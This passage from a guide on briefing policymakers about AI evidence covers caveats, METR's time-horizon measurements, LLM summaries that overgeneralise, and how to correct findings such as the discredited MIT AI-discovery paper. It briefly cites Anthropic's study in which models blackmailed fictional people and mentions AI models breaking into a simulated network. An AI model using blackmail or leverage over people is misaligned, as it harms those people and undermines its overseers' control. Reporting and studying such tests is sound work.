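Leaving out every caveat can do more harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the official UK wording for test results did not mention that a result could be wrong, while New Zealand's wording made the uncertainty clearer. Schneider and colleagues compared such wordings in an experiment in three countries. People who read the UK version were more likely to put the chance of infection at exactly 0% or 100%. They were also the most likely to say that someone with symptoms and a negative test should definitely not self-isolate, so the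 omission could have led infectious people to go to work.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by refusing to simplify. METR argues that if it doesn't summarize its results, people who know less about them will, perhaps less carefully.

### Four kinds of caveat

- A numerical range shows how far off a figure could be. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours.
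- A caveat about the quality of evidence shows how much weight a study can bear. Active Site's laboratory trial, for instance, was too small to rule out a real benefit from AI.
- A caveat about scope shows where the result applies. Anthropic's blackmail study concerned fictional people and models with few options.
- A caveat about disagreement shows that experts read the same evidence differently, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute's researchers did with that study.

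A finding can include one of these caveats and still mislead because it lacks another. A survey of 100,000 visitors to a chatbot's fan site would give a very narrow range for how much people like chatbots, but those visitors wouldn't represent the public. Briefers tend to include the range because researchers have already calculated it, but the finding's scope, which no formula produces, often matters more.

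### Whether caveats cost trust

Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted numbers and their source only slightly less when told the numbers were uncertain, although many briefers worry that admitting uncertainty will make people stop believing them. The five experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, some with a numerical range or a verbal statement of uncertainty and some without. They noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

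Schneider and colleagues reviewed this and similar research and concluded that numbers clearly work better than words for expressing uncertainty. That makes sense, because a range like "between 3.9% and 4.3%" limits how wrong the figure can be, while "there is some uncertainty" lets a suspicious reader imagine an error of any size. If a briefer also needs words, the number should appear next to them. Readers of climate reports interpreted terms like "unlikely" more accurately when the percentage appeared beside the term every time than when it appeared only in a separate table.

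However, Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments about COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans and found that emphasising the uncertainty of projections could reduce trust in science. Playing it down raised support for science-based policy at first, but that gain could shrink or reverse when the projections later changed. A briefer who expects to meet the same minister again next year should care about this possible loss of support as much as the initial gain.

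Caveats don't necessarily bore readers. Bott and colleagues (2019) gave people science news stories with and without caveats. The caveats made the stories seem more cautious but no less interesting.

All three sets of experiments tested members of the public. The best evidence on officials is a study by Vivalt and Coville, in which a minority of participants were policymakers. Participants took more notice of uncertainty when real money was at stake, which suggests that officials can use a numerical caveat, at least when a decision depends on it.

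The Winton Centre found in tests that audiences trusted balanced messages more than persuasive ones, but the tests don't show how much of the extra trust came from caveats. The balanced approach combined several things, including stating the uncertainties, describing the quality of the evidence and correcting likely misunderstandings. It's also unclear from the Centre's summary whether the audiences included officials. But the Centre did ask policymakers what they wanted from summaries of policy evidence, and they wanted to see how good the evidence was, along with a policy's effectiveness, financial costs and negative consequences.

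Trust is therefore a weak reason to drop a caveat, especially a numerical one. Limited time and memory are better reasons.

### How METR titled a surprising result

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

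METR expected people to share the main graph without reading the paper, so the graph's title mattered more than anything else METR wrote. In August 2025, METR published an account of how it chose that title. It decided against the paper's neutral title, which only said what the trial measured, because viewers would then have drawn their own conclusion, and METR thought it could write a better one.

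One option was to lead with the gap between expected and actual speed, using words like "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for this gap was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. The plausible range for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%, so it nearly included no effect, but even a 2% slowdown was far from the speedup the developers had predicted. METR also thought the gap was more likely than the slowdown to hold for other developers and later models.

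METR instead chose to say that AI had slowed these developers down. The trial had measured a real slowdown, and METR was confident in the measurement. The result also conflicted with METR's earlier research, which showed AI completing longer and longer tasks, and with what many of its staff believed about AI progress. If those beliefs were wrong, playing down the slowdown would have misled people. METR would have been choosing its headline to fit what it already believed, which easily leads to selective reporting.

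METR then used the graph's title and subtitle to prevent the misreading it feared most, that AI tools are useless. They specified that the study covered early-2025 AI and experienced open-source developers working on large, complex projects, and they gave the number of developers and tasks. Readers who saw only the graph still learned the main limits on the study's scope.

METR had to write one title for everybody, but someone briefing a single minister can choose the result that bears on that minister's decision. For a finance minister whose growth forecast relies on surveys of how much time workers think AI saves them, the most important result is the gap between how much developers thought AI helped them and how much it did, because it suggests that such survey answers can be badly wrong. Some people learned of this gap despite the title. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR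 Time Horizons*, the host recalled the trial as showing that developers were bad at estimating how much AI helped them.

The date in the title soon turned out to be a necessary caveat. In February 2026, METR published early results from a second round of the study. Developers who had taken part in the first round were now about 18% faster with AI (plausible range: 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The claim "AI slows developers down" was accurate for the tools in the first round, but few developers still use them, so a briefer who repeats it without the date is giving policymakers outdated information.

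### What readers took from the time horizon

METR had learned to take care over titles partly from its best-known result. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In a description of its method from March 2026, METR gives a formula that simplifies to:

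chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours. A β of about 0.6 roughly fits its results, and the formula then gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Changing "half the time" in the definition to "four times in five" therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

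The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying the chart of these horizons and AI companies competing for the best score. METR had the more modest aim of helping policymakers and the public understand the pace of progress.

METR found that many readers took its trend to cover all tasks, when METR was comfortable making claims only about software tasks that a computer can mark. The paper discussed this limit at length, but many of the people who needed the caveat read the blog post instead, and METR later wished that the post had been clearer.

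In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors published a list of the metric's limits on METR's site, along with common mistakes. These are the ones that seem most likely to mislead a policymaker:

- **The horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own.** It measures the human labour that the AI replaces, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person.
- It varies enormously between kinds of work. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. One model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.
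- A horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- **Doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate.** The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

It is also a mistake to read a 50% success rate as a 50% chance of success on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A department choosing which jobs to give an AI agent might therefore be able to find ones that the agent reliably gets right.

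### How wide the error bars are

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Three months later, its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

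The intervals grew because the tests had become too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* points out that METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. A test with few tasks that a model can't solve can show that the model is capable, but it can't measure how capable. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

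Another objection, made in *How to game the METR plot*, is that the original data included only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. Solving one or two more of them could noticeably raise a model's score. Many of the tasks also involved cybersecurity contests and machine learning, which AI companies were already training their models to do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace most office workers.

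The pace of improvement is much more certain than the figure for any one model. According to Lee, GPT-3.5 could complete 30-second tasks and Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour ones, a 1,440-fold increase, or about ten and a half doublings. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were only six hours, there would have been nine and a half doublings in the same period, and each would have taken about 10% longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and likewise found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make a model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

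Even when measured well, a doubling of AI's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

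METR measured a 50% horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. It is more important to tell policymakers that the tests used tidy problems than to give them the range, because the range doesn't cover the largest uncertainty, which is how well the result carries over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress, but it puts the 50% horizon for this work at around three hours or less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence at 80% success and finds that extrapolations of METR's trend exceed OpenAI's internal horizon by a factor of 33. That factor is rough, because the comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's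 own measurements and the tasks differ.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a caveat in its title. METR's latest update, from 20 November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

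### A rule for keeping caveats

A briefing should include the caveats that would change the listener's decision or prevent a foreseeable misreading. The rest belong in a longer document that the listener can keep.

The part about decisions comes from the value of information, since a caveat is also information. The part about misreading comes from the score in the worked example, which subtracted the chance of a harmful misreading (m) times the harm it would do (h). A caveat helps by lowering m.

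For the cyber range result, m was 0.4 and h was 4. Suppose that saying "nobody was defending the network" takes ten seconds and halves m. That saves 0.8 points, or 4.8 points a minute. The best finding in the table scored 0.86, so a well-chosen caveat can be worth more than another finding. Explaining the Windows feature that AISI had turned off might take thirty seconds and lower m by only 0.01, which saves 0.08 points a minute. These inputs are invented, like the earlier ones, but the gap between the two caveats is so large that better guesses would hardly close it.

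Suppose a legislator wants to know how often a cybersecurity law should require the government to review its technical standards. The answer depends on how fast AI is improving, so the briefer plans to mention the time horizon trend.

| Caveat | How much it matters | What it does for this legislator | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks are software tasks | Horizons for some other work are 40 to 100 times shorter | Prevents "AI can do any job of this length" | Spoken |
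| The AI succeeds half the time | At 80% success, 12 hours becomes a little over one | Prevents "We can leave AI to do this" | Spoken |
| Length means human working time | AI usually finishes several times faster | Prevents "AI works alone for 12 hours" | Spoken |
| The range for one model is 5 to 66 hours | Changes the doubling time only slightly | Does not change how often to review | Written |
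| Some of the test tasks are public | Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 | Does not change how often to review | Written |
| METR averages human times in a particular way | Another average would raise them by about 25% | Does not change how often to review | Written |

The answers would differ for an official applying a rule that covers any model with a horizon above 16 hours. The range of 5 to 66 hours includes that threshold, so it is uncertain whether the rule covers Opus 4.6, and the first sentence has to give the range. A briefer who reuses old caveats can easily leave out the one that matters for a new decision.

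The rule can also fail when many small caveats point the same way. METR reviewed the choices behind its estimates and found that most reasonable alternatives would lower recent 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, using another curve could lower the estimate by up to 35%, using only private tasks lowered it by 40%, and correcting errors in the human times might lower it by about 30%. If these effects were independent, together they would reduce 12 hours to about 3.3 (12 × 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.7), which is below the published range. They overlap, so the combined reduction is probably smaller. At least one correction also goes the other way, as ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Still, a briefer who judged each caveat alone would drop them all. The briefer can cover them in one sentence: "Most of the proposed corrections would lower this number."

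Briefers find it hard to foresee misreadings because they already know what the finding means. METR prepared for its developer trial by reviewing how people had reacted to the time horizon paper. A briefer can similarly spend an hour reading headlines and posts about a finding. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to alarmed posts in May 2026 by pointing out that the chart showed 50% success and covered only software development. A briefer who had seen those posts would know to state both caveats aloud.

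Disagreement among experts should go through the same test. Most critics of the time horizon dispute whether its tasks resemble real work, and fewer dispute that models are quickly getting better at them. The disagreement about real work can go in the written version for the legislator choosing a review period, but it is the main thing to tell a minister who asks whether AI will replace half the department.

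Someone trying to persuade policymakers could misuse the rule. If a briefer drops only caveats that weaken their preferred conclusion, they didn't use the rule to choose them.

### One finding at three lengths

METR tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. A briefer can prepare three versions before a meeting. The shortest should be true even if the listener never sees the others:

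> "Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete in about half of attempts doubled roughly every seven months, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person."

With half a minute, the briefer can deal with the likely misreadings:

> "Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time doubled roughly every seven months. Length here means how long the tasks take people. AI is usually much faster, so completing an hours-long task doesn't mean it worked alone for hours. The tests used tidy tasks that a computer could mark, and AI does worse on work that is messy or needs judgement. Progress is still rapid, but I'd rely on the rough rate of progress rather than the figure for any one model."

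The written version can carry the rest:

> "METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures how long skilled people take to do software tasks and how often AI models succeed at them. Between 2019 and 2025, the best models came to complete longer tasks half the time, with the length doubling about every seven months, and growth was faster in 2025. Reanalysis suggests that the doubling time is fairly reliable but that estimates for single models are not. In early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, and most proposed corrections would lower that figure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tests unreliable and has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The results may not carry over to ordinary work. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. Some critics think the test tasks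 are too artificial to support predictions about jobs. The major AI companies give METR free computing credits but no money."

The longest version still fits on half a page. It leaves out the curve, the averaging and the public tasks, which an aide can find in METR's notes.

### What happens to caveats in a summary

An aide may well give the written version to a chatbot and read only the summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested 4,900 summaries from ten AI models to see how well they kept the limits of scientific findings. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. A typical error would be changing "the drug helped patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients".

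"Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research" reports that AI summaries were nearly five times more likely than human-written ones to contain a broad generalisation. That figure needs a caveat because it is an odds ratio (4.85), not a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, their odds of doing so would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives a probability of about 35%, so the AI summaries would be three and a half times as likely to overgeneralise.

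The models in the study are now old, and current ones may do better, but this shouldn't be assumed because the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. A briefer can check in a few minutes by asking two or three current chatbots for a three-sentence summary of the document and seeing which caveats the summaries include.

Caveats are probably most likely to survive in a summary if they are part of the main sentence. Someone summarizing a report can easily leave out a final paragraph on limitations, but they can't shorten "the software tasks that AI could complete about half the time" without changing the claim. METR similarly put "early-2025" and "experienced" in the title of its graph.

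Summaries lose details whoever writes them. Newsroom America's article on the November update reports that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, but the original paper's long-run figure was about seven months. Four months is closer to the pace of 2025, when horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four. A legislator setting a review period needs to know which rate the briefer means.

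### Whether hedged language can produce urgent action

Some campaigners think this much care is a mistake. They argue that politicians hear confident language all day, and that a warning full of "might" and "perhaps" sounds like permission to wait. They add that someone who sounds too sure loses credibility mainly with technical experts, who don't make the laws, and that anyone who wants the nuances can read them elsewhere.

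The argument for fewer caveats has some force. A hundred UK parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign statement, which contained no error bars. A briefer can also mislead policymakers by adding so many caveats that a serious danger seems smaller than the evidence suggests.

But politicians ask technical experts what to think. The cyber security aide in the worked example will read the AISI report and notice that nobody was defending the network. If the briefer left that out, the aide will tell the legislator. Kreps and Kriner's finding about reversed projections suggests that the public can react badly too.

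METR accepts that there may be a place for communication closer to advocacy, but it generally puts accuracy first, even when this reduces its influence. It tries to produce research that would convince its own staff and an informed sceptic, and avoids tests it considers meaningless but expects to provoke strong emotions. It seems to have had influence anyway. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told The Indian Express that its time horizon work had been "hugely influential". This only partly supports METR's approach, because some of the influence came from readers who ignored the caveats.

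The campaigners' argument also confuses confidence in a finding with confidence in a recommendation. An engineer who sees a crack in a bridge may put the chance of collapse tonight at 2% and still be certain that the council should close the bridge, because a collapse would be so much worse than a night's detour. The engineer can report the 2% and still say "Close it now" without hedging. A campaigner who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe can likewise say how uncertain the risk is and still call for urgent action.

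## Checking what was understood and correcting it later

A briefer can choose good findings, keep the right caveats and still leave a legislator with the wrong idea. The easiest way to check is to ask, before the meeting ends, "If a colleague asked you what this test showed, how would you put it?" Legislators have to explain things to colleagues anyway, so the question doesn't sound like an exam.

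A good answer includes the finding and its main limit. For the Zero Energy result, it might be "AI broke into a realistic company network, but nobody was defending it." If the legislator leaves out the limit, the briefer can repeat it in ten seconds.

The legislator's own questions also show how much they understood. A legislator who asks "Would a security team have stopped it?" has followed the test, but one who asks "Who at OpenAI ordered the attack?" still needs the explanation of how developers train AI models.

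A policymaker's nods and thanks are weak evidence that they understood a finding. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) checked whether Brazilian officials were paying attention to a phone survey by asking if their tax reminders mentioned a 1988 reform of the constitution. About one respondent in ten said yes, although no sensible reminder would mention it.

### Four outcomes

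A briefing can succeed in one way and fail in another, so it helps to look for four outcomes separately.

| Outcome | What would show it for the Zero Energy result |
|---|---|
| Understood | The legislator can restate the result and its main limit |
| Believed | The legislator thinks a break-in at a real company is more likely than before |
| Used | The legislator asks a minister whether the bill's security duties are strict enough |
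| Decided better | The legislator supports duties that serve the public better than the ones they would otherwise have supported |

Politicians can use a finding they barely understand to defend a position they already held. Better decisions are the hardest outcome to observe, because nobody sees what the legislator would have done without the briefing. Results can also mislead about whether a decision was good, since the official who adopted the £15 million rule after the alarming study decided well even if the harm was never going to happen.

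One in three of the briefed lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's statement, which counts as use. García Martínez reports that MPs later asked about extinction risk in committee meetings. The wording of those questions would be better evidence of understanding, because it would show what the MPs thought the risk was.

### Trials of giving officials research

Hjort and colleagues ran one of the strongest trials of whether research changes what officials do. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described studies showing that such letters increase tax payments, took questions and handed out a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

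Surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received an invitation. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from about zero to 21. Because most invited mayors did not attend, an invitation raised the share by only about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3).

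Officials in the comparison group misjudged the letters' effect by about 7 percentage points on average, and attending the session reduced that error by 1.4 points. Hjort and colleagues could not observe whether people paid more tax, so the evidence that the mayors made better decisions comes from the earlier studies of the letters. The mayors may also have acted because they learned that such letters exist, so a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

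In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed officials studies of programmes for young children. About a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs. The rest gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. One study was 11 times as large as another and, under standard assumptions, should have counted about 11 times as much, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the weight. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials responded more to good news than to bad.

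This trial is encouraging for a briefer on AI who recommends something cheap that the listener can do alone. The closest match in the worked example is the security agency's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours, which the head of a department could order. The trial is much less informative about a licensing law for AI developers. The mayors heard that a policy had worked elsewhere, but there aren't yet several trials of AI licensing to show a legislator. Experts also disagree about how large the harm is, and a legislator can't pass a law alone.

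Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021, *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*) randomly divided 96 US congressional offices into two groups. Staff in one group discussed what they needed to know about child and family policy, then met researchers who knew those subjects. The other group received publicly available research materials.

Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. The share of offices that introduced at least one such bill was 23% higher in the group that met researchers. Those offices also rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand issues. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued research for making specific decisions or for defending existing proposals. Three independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference by chance about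 14% of the time, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the bills.

Crowley and colleagues measured the use of research only through the wording of bills, so a bill that cites a bad study counts the same as one that cites a good study. Their method of starting with an office's questions could work for AI, since it doesn't require experts to agree on the answers. But on a disputed risk, two offices could both cite more research and support opposite laws.

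Email can also change what legislators say. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about three-quarters of roughly 4,050 US state legislators to receive up to 75 emails with short research summaries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those legislators published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used research language. They used more statistical terms but wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. A legislator can pick up a phrase from an email without understanding it, so these counts are weak evidence of understanding or other outcomes.

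Scott and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which a nonpartisan technical briefing made legislators 60% more likely to support a bill. The political scientist Adam Zelizer has run experiments of this kind, including those in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018). He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had briefed about 75 members of a southern US state legislature on real bills on behalf of a caucus (a group of legislators with a shared interest). An increase in support shows that a briefing improved legislators' decisions only if the bill deserved support.

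Across four experiments in two state legislatures, *Limits of Lobbying* found that a nonpartisan staff member influenced legislators more than a passionate citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did. This finding probably applies to AI better than findings about particular messages do, because legislators have the same reason to discount advocates on AI as they did in the experiments.

### Advice that few people have tested

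Most guidance for researchers who want to influence policy has much less evidence behind it than these trials. Oliver and Cairney (2019), in *The dos and don’ts of influencing policy*, reviewed 86 publications that offered such advice, mainly blogs, letters and editorials. They condensed it into eight tips:

1. Do high-quality research.
2. Make it relevant and readable.
3. Understand how policymaking works.
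4. Be accessible to policymakers.
5. Decide whether to be an advocate or an honest broker.
6. Build relationships.
7. Be entrepreneurial, or find someone who is.
8. Keep asking whether the effort is working.

Oliver and Cairney found that many of the publications gave advice without showing that it worked. The publications often cited one another, sometimes repeating the exact phrasing, so their agreement deserves little more weight than a single publication would.

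Specific advice also conflicts. Some guides tell academics to make simple, definitive statements, while others tell them to convey complexity. None of this shows that the tips are wrong, and several are hard to dispute. The advice from ControlAI and other AI briefers also comes mostly from experience. A briefer can reasonably try it, but should ask listeners to restate the findings before concluding that it works.

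### The MIT paper on AI and scientific discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described how a large, unnamed US company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. The Decoder lists the claimed results: 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The scientists already most productive supposedly gained the most.

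The paper was cited in testimony to Congress that same month, and the journal Nature highlighted it weeks later, according to Dugan and Lahart in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan emailed Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had supported the work. Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date and wondered why a company would keep such a valuable invention secret.

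Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. MIT kept its review confidential, so others continued to rely on the paper. On 27 March, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented the 44% increase to Congress as an established result. Innovation Growth Lab featured the paper in its *Experimentation Webinar Series* the same day. Five days later, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited the paper in *The transformative power of AI* (2025) as evidence that AI benefits high performers most in complex work.

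On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the unpublished paper was already affecting projections about AI and science. Dugan and Lahart report that Elkan knew of only two US materials companies with so many scientists, Corning and 3M, and that both denied running the experiment or sharing data. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data came from a real company but admitted faking the agreement to use it.

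Asking the last of the five soundness questions would have given anyone briefing policymakers a reason for caution long before May. Nobody had repeated the study, and nobody could try without knowing which company it described. The testimony, the speech and the briefing to Congress all depended on the same data, though they made the result look well supported.

People who had relied on the paper responded to MIT's statement in different ways. The lab removed its webinar recording and posted a dated explanation. The Atlantic's podcast episode *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), which had discussed the paper in January, now opens with an editor's note. In July 2026, the European Central Bank's page for Lagarde's speech still listed the paper without a correction. Lagarde had cited two other studies for the same point, so it may still hold, but readers of the page can't tell that one of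 the three studies cited for it no longer supports it.

Within days, the Congressional Research Service issued a revised briefing that removed the study and included a note naming the paper and quoting the MIT statement. This is a good model, though it has two weaknesses. The note doesn't repeat the 44% figure, so an aide who remembers only the number may not realise that it has been removed. The briefing also still says the findings highlight how much is unknown about which workers AI will affect most, although both remaining studies found that less experienced workers gained more. That conclusion made more sense when the briefing included the removed study, which disagreed with the other two.

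### When a correction is owed

A briefer owes a correction when a finding turns out to be wrong and the policymaker might still act on it or repeat it. This applies even if the briefer did nothing wrong. Analysts writing for Congress in March could not have known about MIT's confidential review, but their readers still needed to hear its outcome.

The official in the earlier example adopted a £15 million rule because an alarming study led them to raise their estimate of the chance of a £100 million harm from 10% to 40%. If the study was worthless, the estimate should return to 10%, making the expected loss £10 million, which is £5 million less than the rule costs. A correction before the vote would therefore save £5 million in expectation. A correction afterwards could still help if the government can change or repeal the rule.

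If a decision is close, briefers should mention a serious doubt about a study even before anyone has settled it. The official can take the doubt into account without ignoring the study. Suppose the estimate is 40% if the study is sound and 10% if it is worthless, and there is a 50% chance that it is worthless. The official's estimate should then be 25%, which is still above the 15% threshold for justifying the rule. It would fall below the threshold only if the chance that the study is worthless exceeded about 83%.

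A correction should include what the briefer originally said, what has changed and what remains true:

> "In March I told you that an AI tool helped scientists discover 44% more materials. MIT now says it has no confidence in the data, so please don't use that figure. The other two studies I mentioned still stand, and both found that less experienced workers gained most."

A correction should go to everyone who heard the original briefing, including aides, with a request to forward it to anyone they told. Admitting a mistake may reduce trust somewhat at first, but a policymaker who learns about the mistake from an opponent has more reason to doubt the briefer's other findings.

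### Findings that newer models have overtaken

Some findings were right when published but no longer describe current AI, such as the slowdown in METR's developer trial and Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate. A briefer should call newer results an update, because "correction" suggests that the original researchers made a mistake. That word suits cases like the MIT paper's withdrawal, where calling the news an update would hide a mistake.

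**Briefings should give the date and the model's name with every result.** "In tests published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network" will still be true in 2028, but a listener who hears "AI can break into company networks" can't tell how old the evidence is, and that claim may become more or less true over time.

A briefer who keeps a list of which legislators heard which findings can send them a correction on the day a finding turns out to be wrong. Nobody can remember after 140 briefings who heard a particular figure, but a few words written down after each meeting are enough.

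**Say in advance what would change the message.** A briefer who commits to this beforehand, as Hong and colleagues did to their main measure, will find it harder to dismiss unwelcome evidence when it arrives. The list might look like this:

| What the listener heard | Tested | Who heard it | What would change the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, results published December 2026 | Legislator | A similar test in which a security team stops the models |
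| Open-weight models match closed ones at hacking after four to seven months | Recent open-weight models, as of December 2026 | Cyber security aide | A new measurement outside that range |
| Novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks | Leading models of mid-2025 | Minister | A trial of newer models that finds a clear benefit |

AI changes too fast for a briefer to write to everyone about each new model. If a new result would change a decision a listener is about to make, the briefer should send it immediately. Other updates can wait for the next meeting, which could begin with, "Last time I told you about a test of models from 2025. Here's what has changed."
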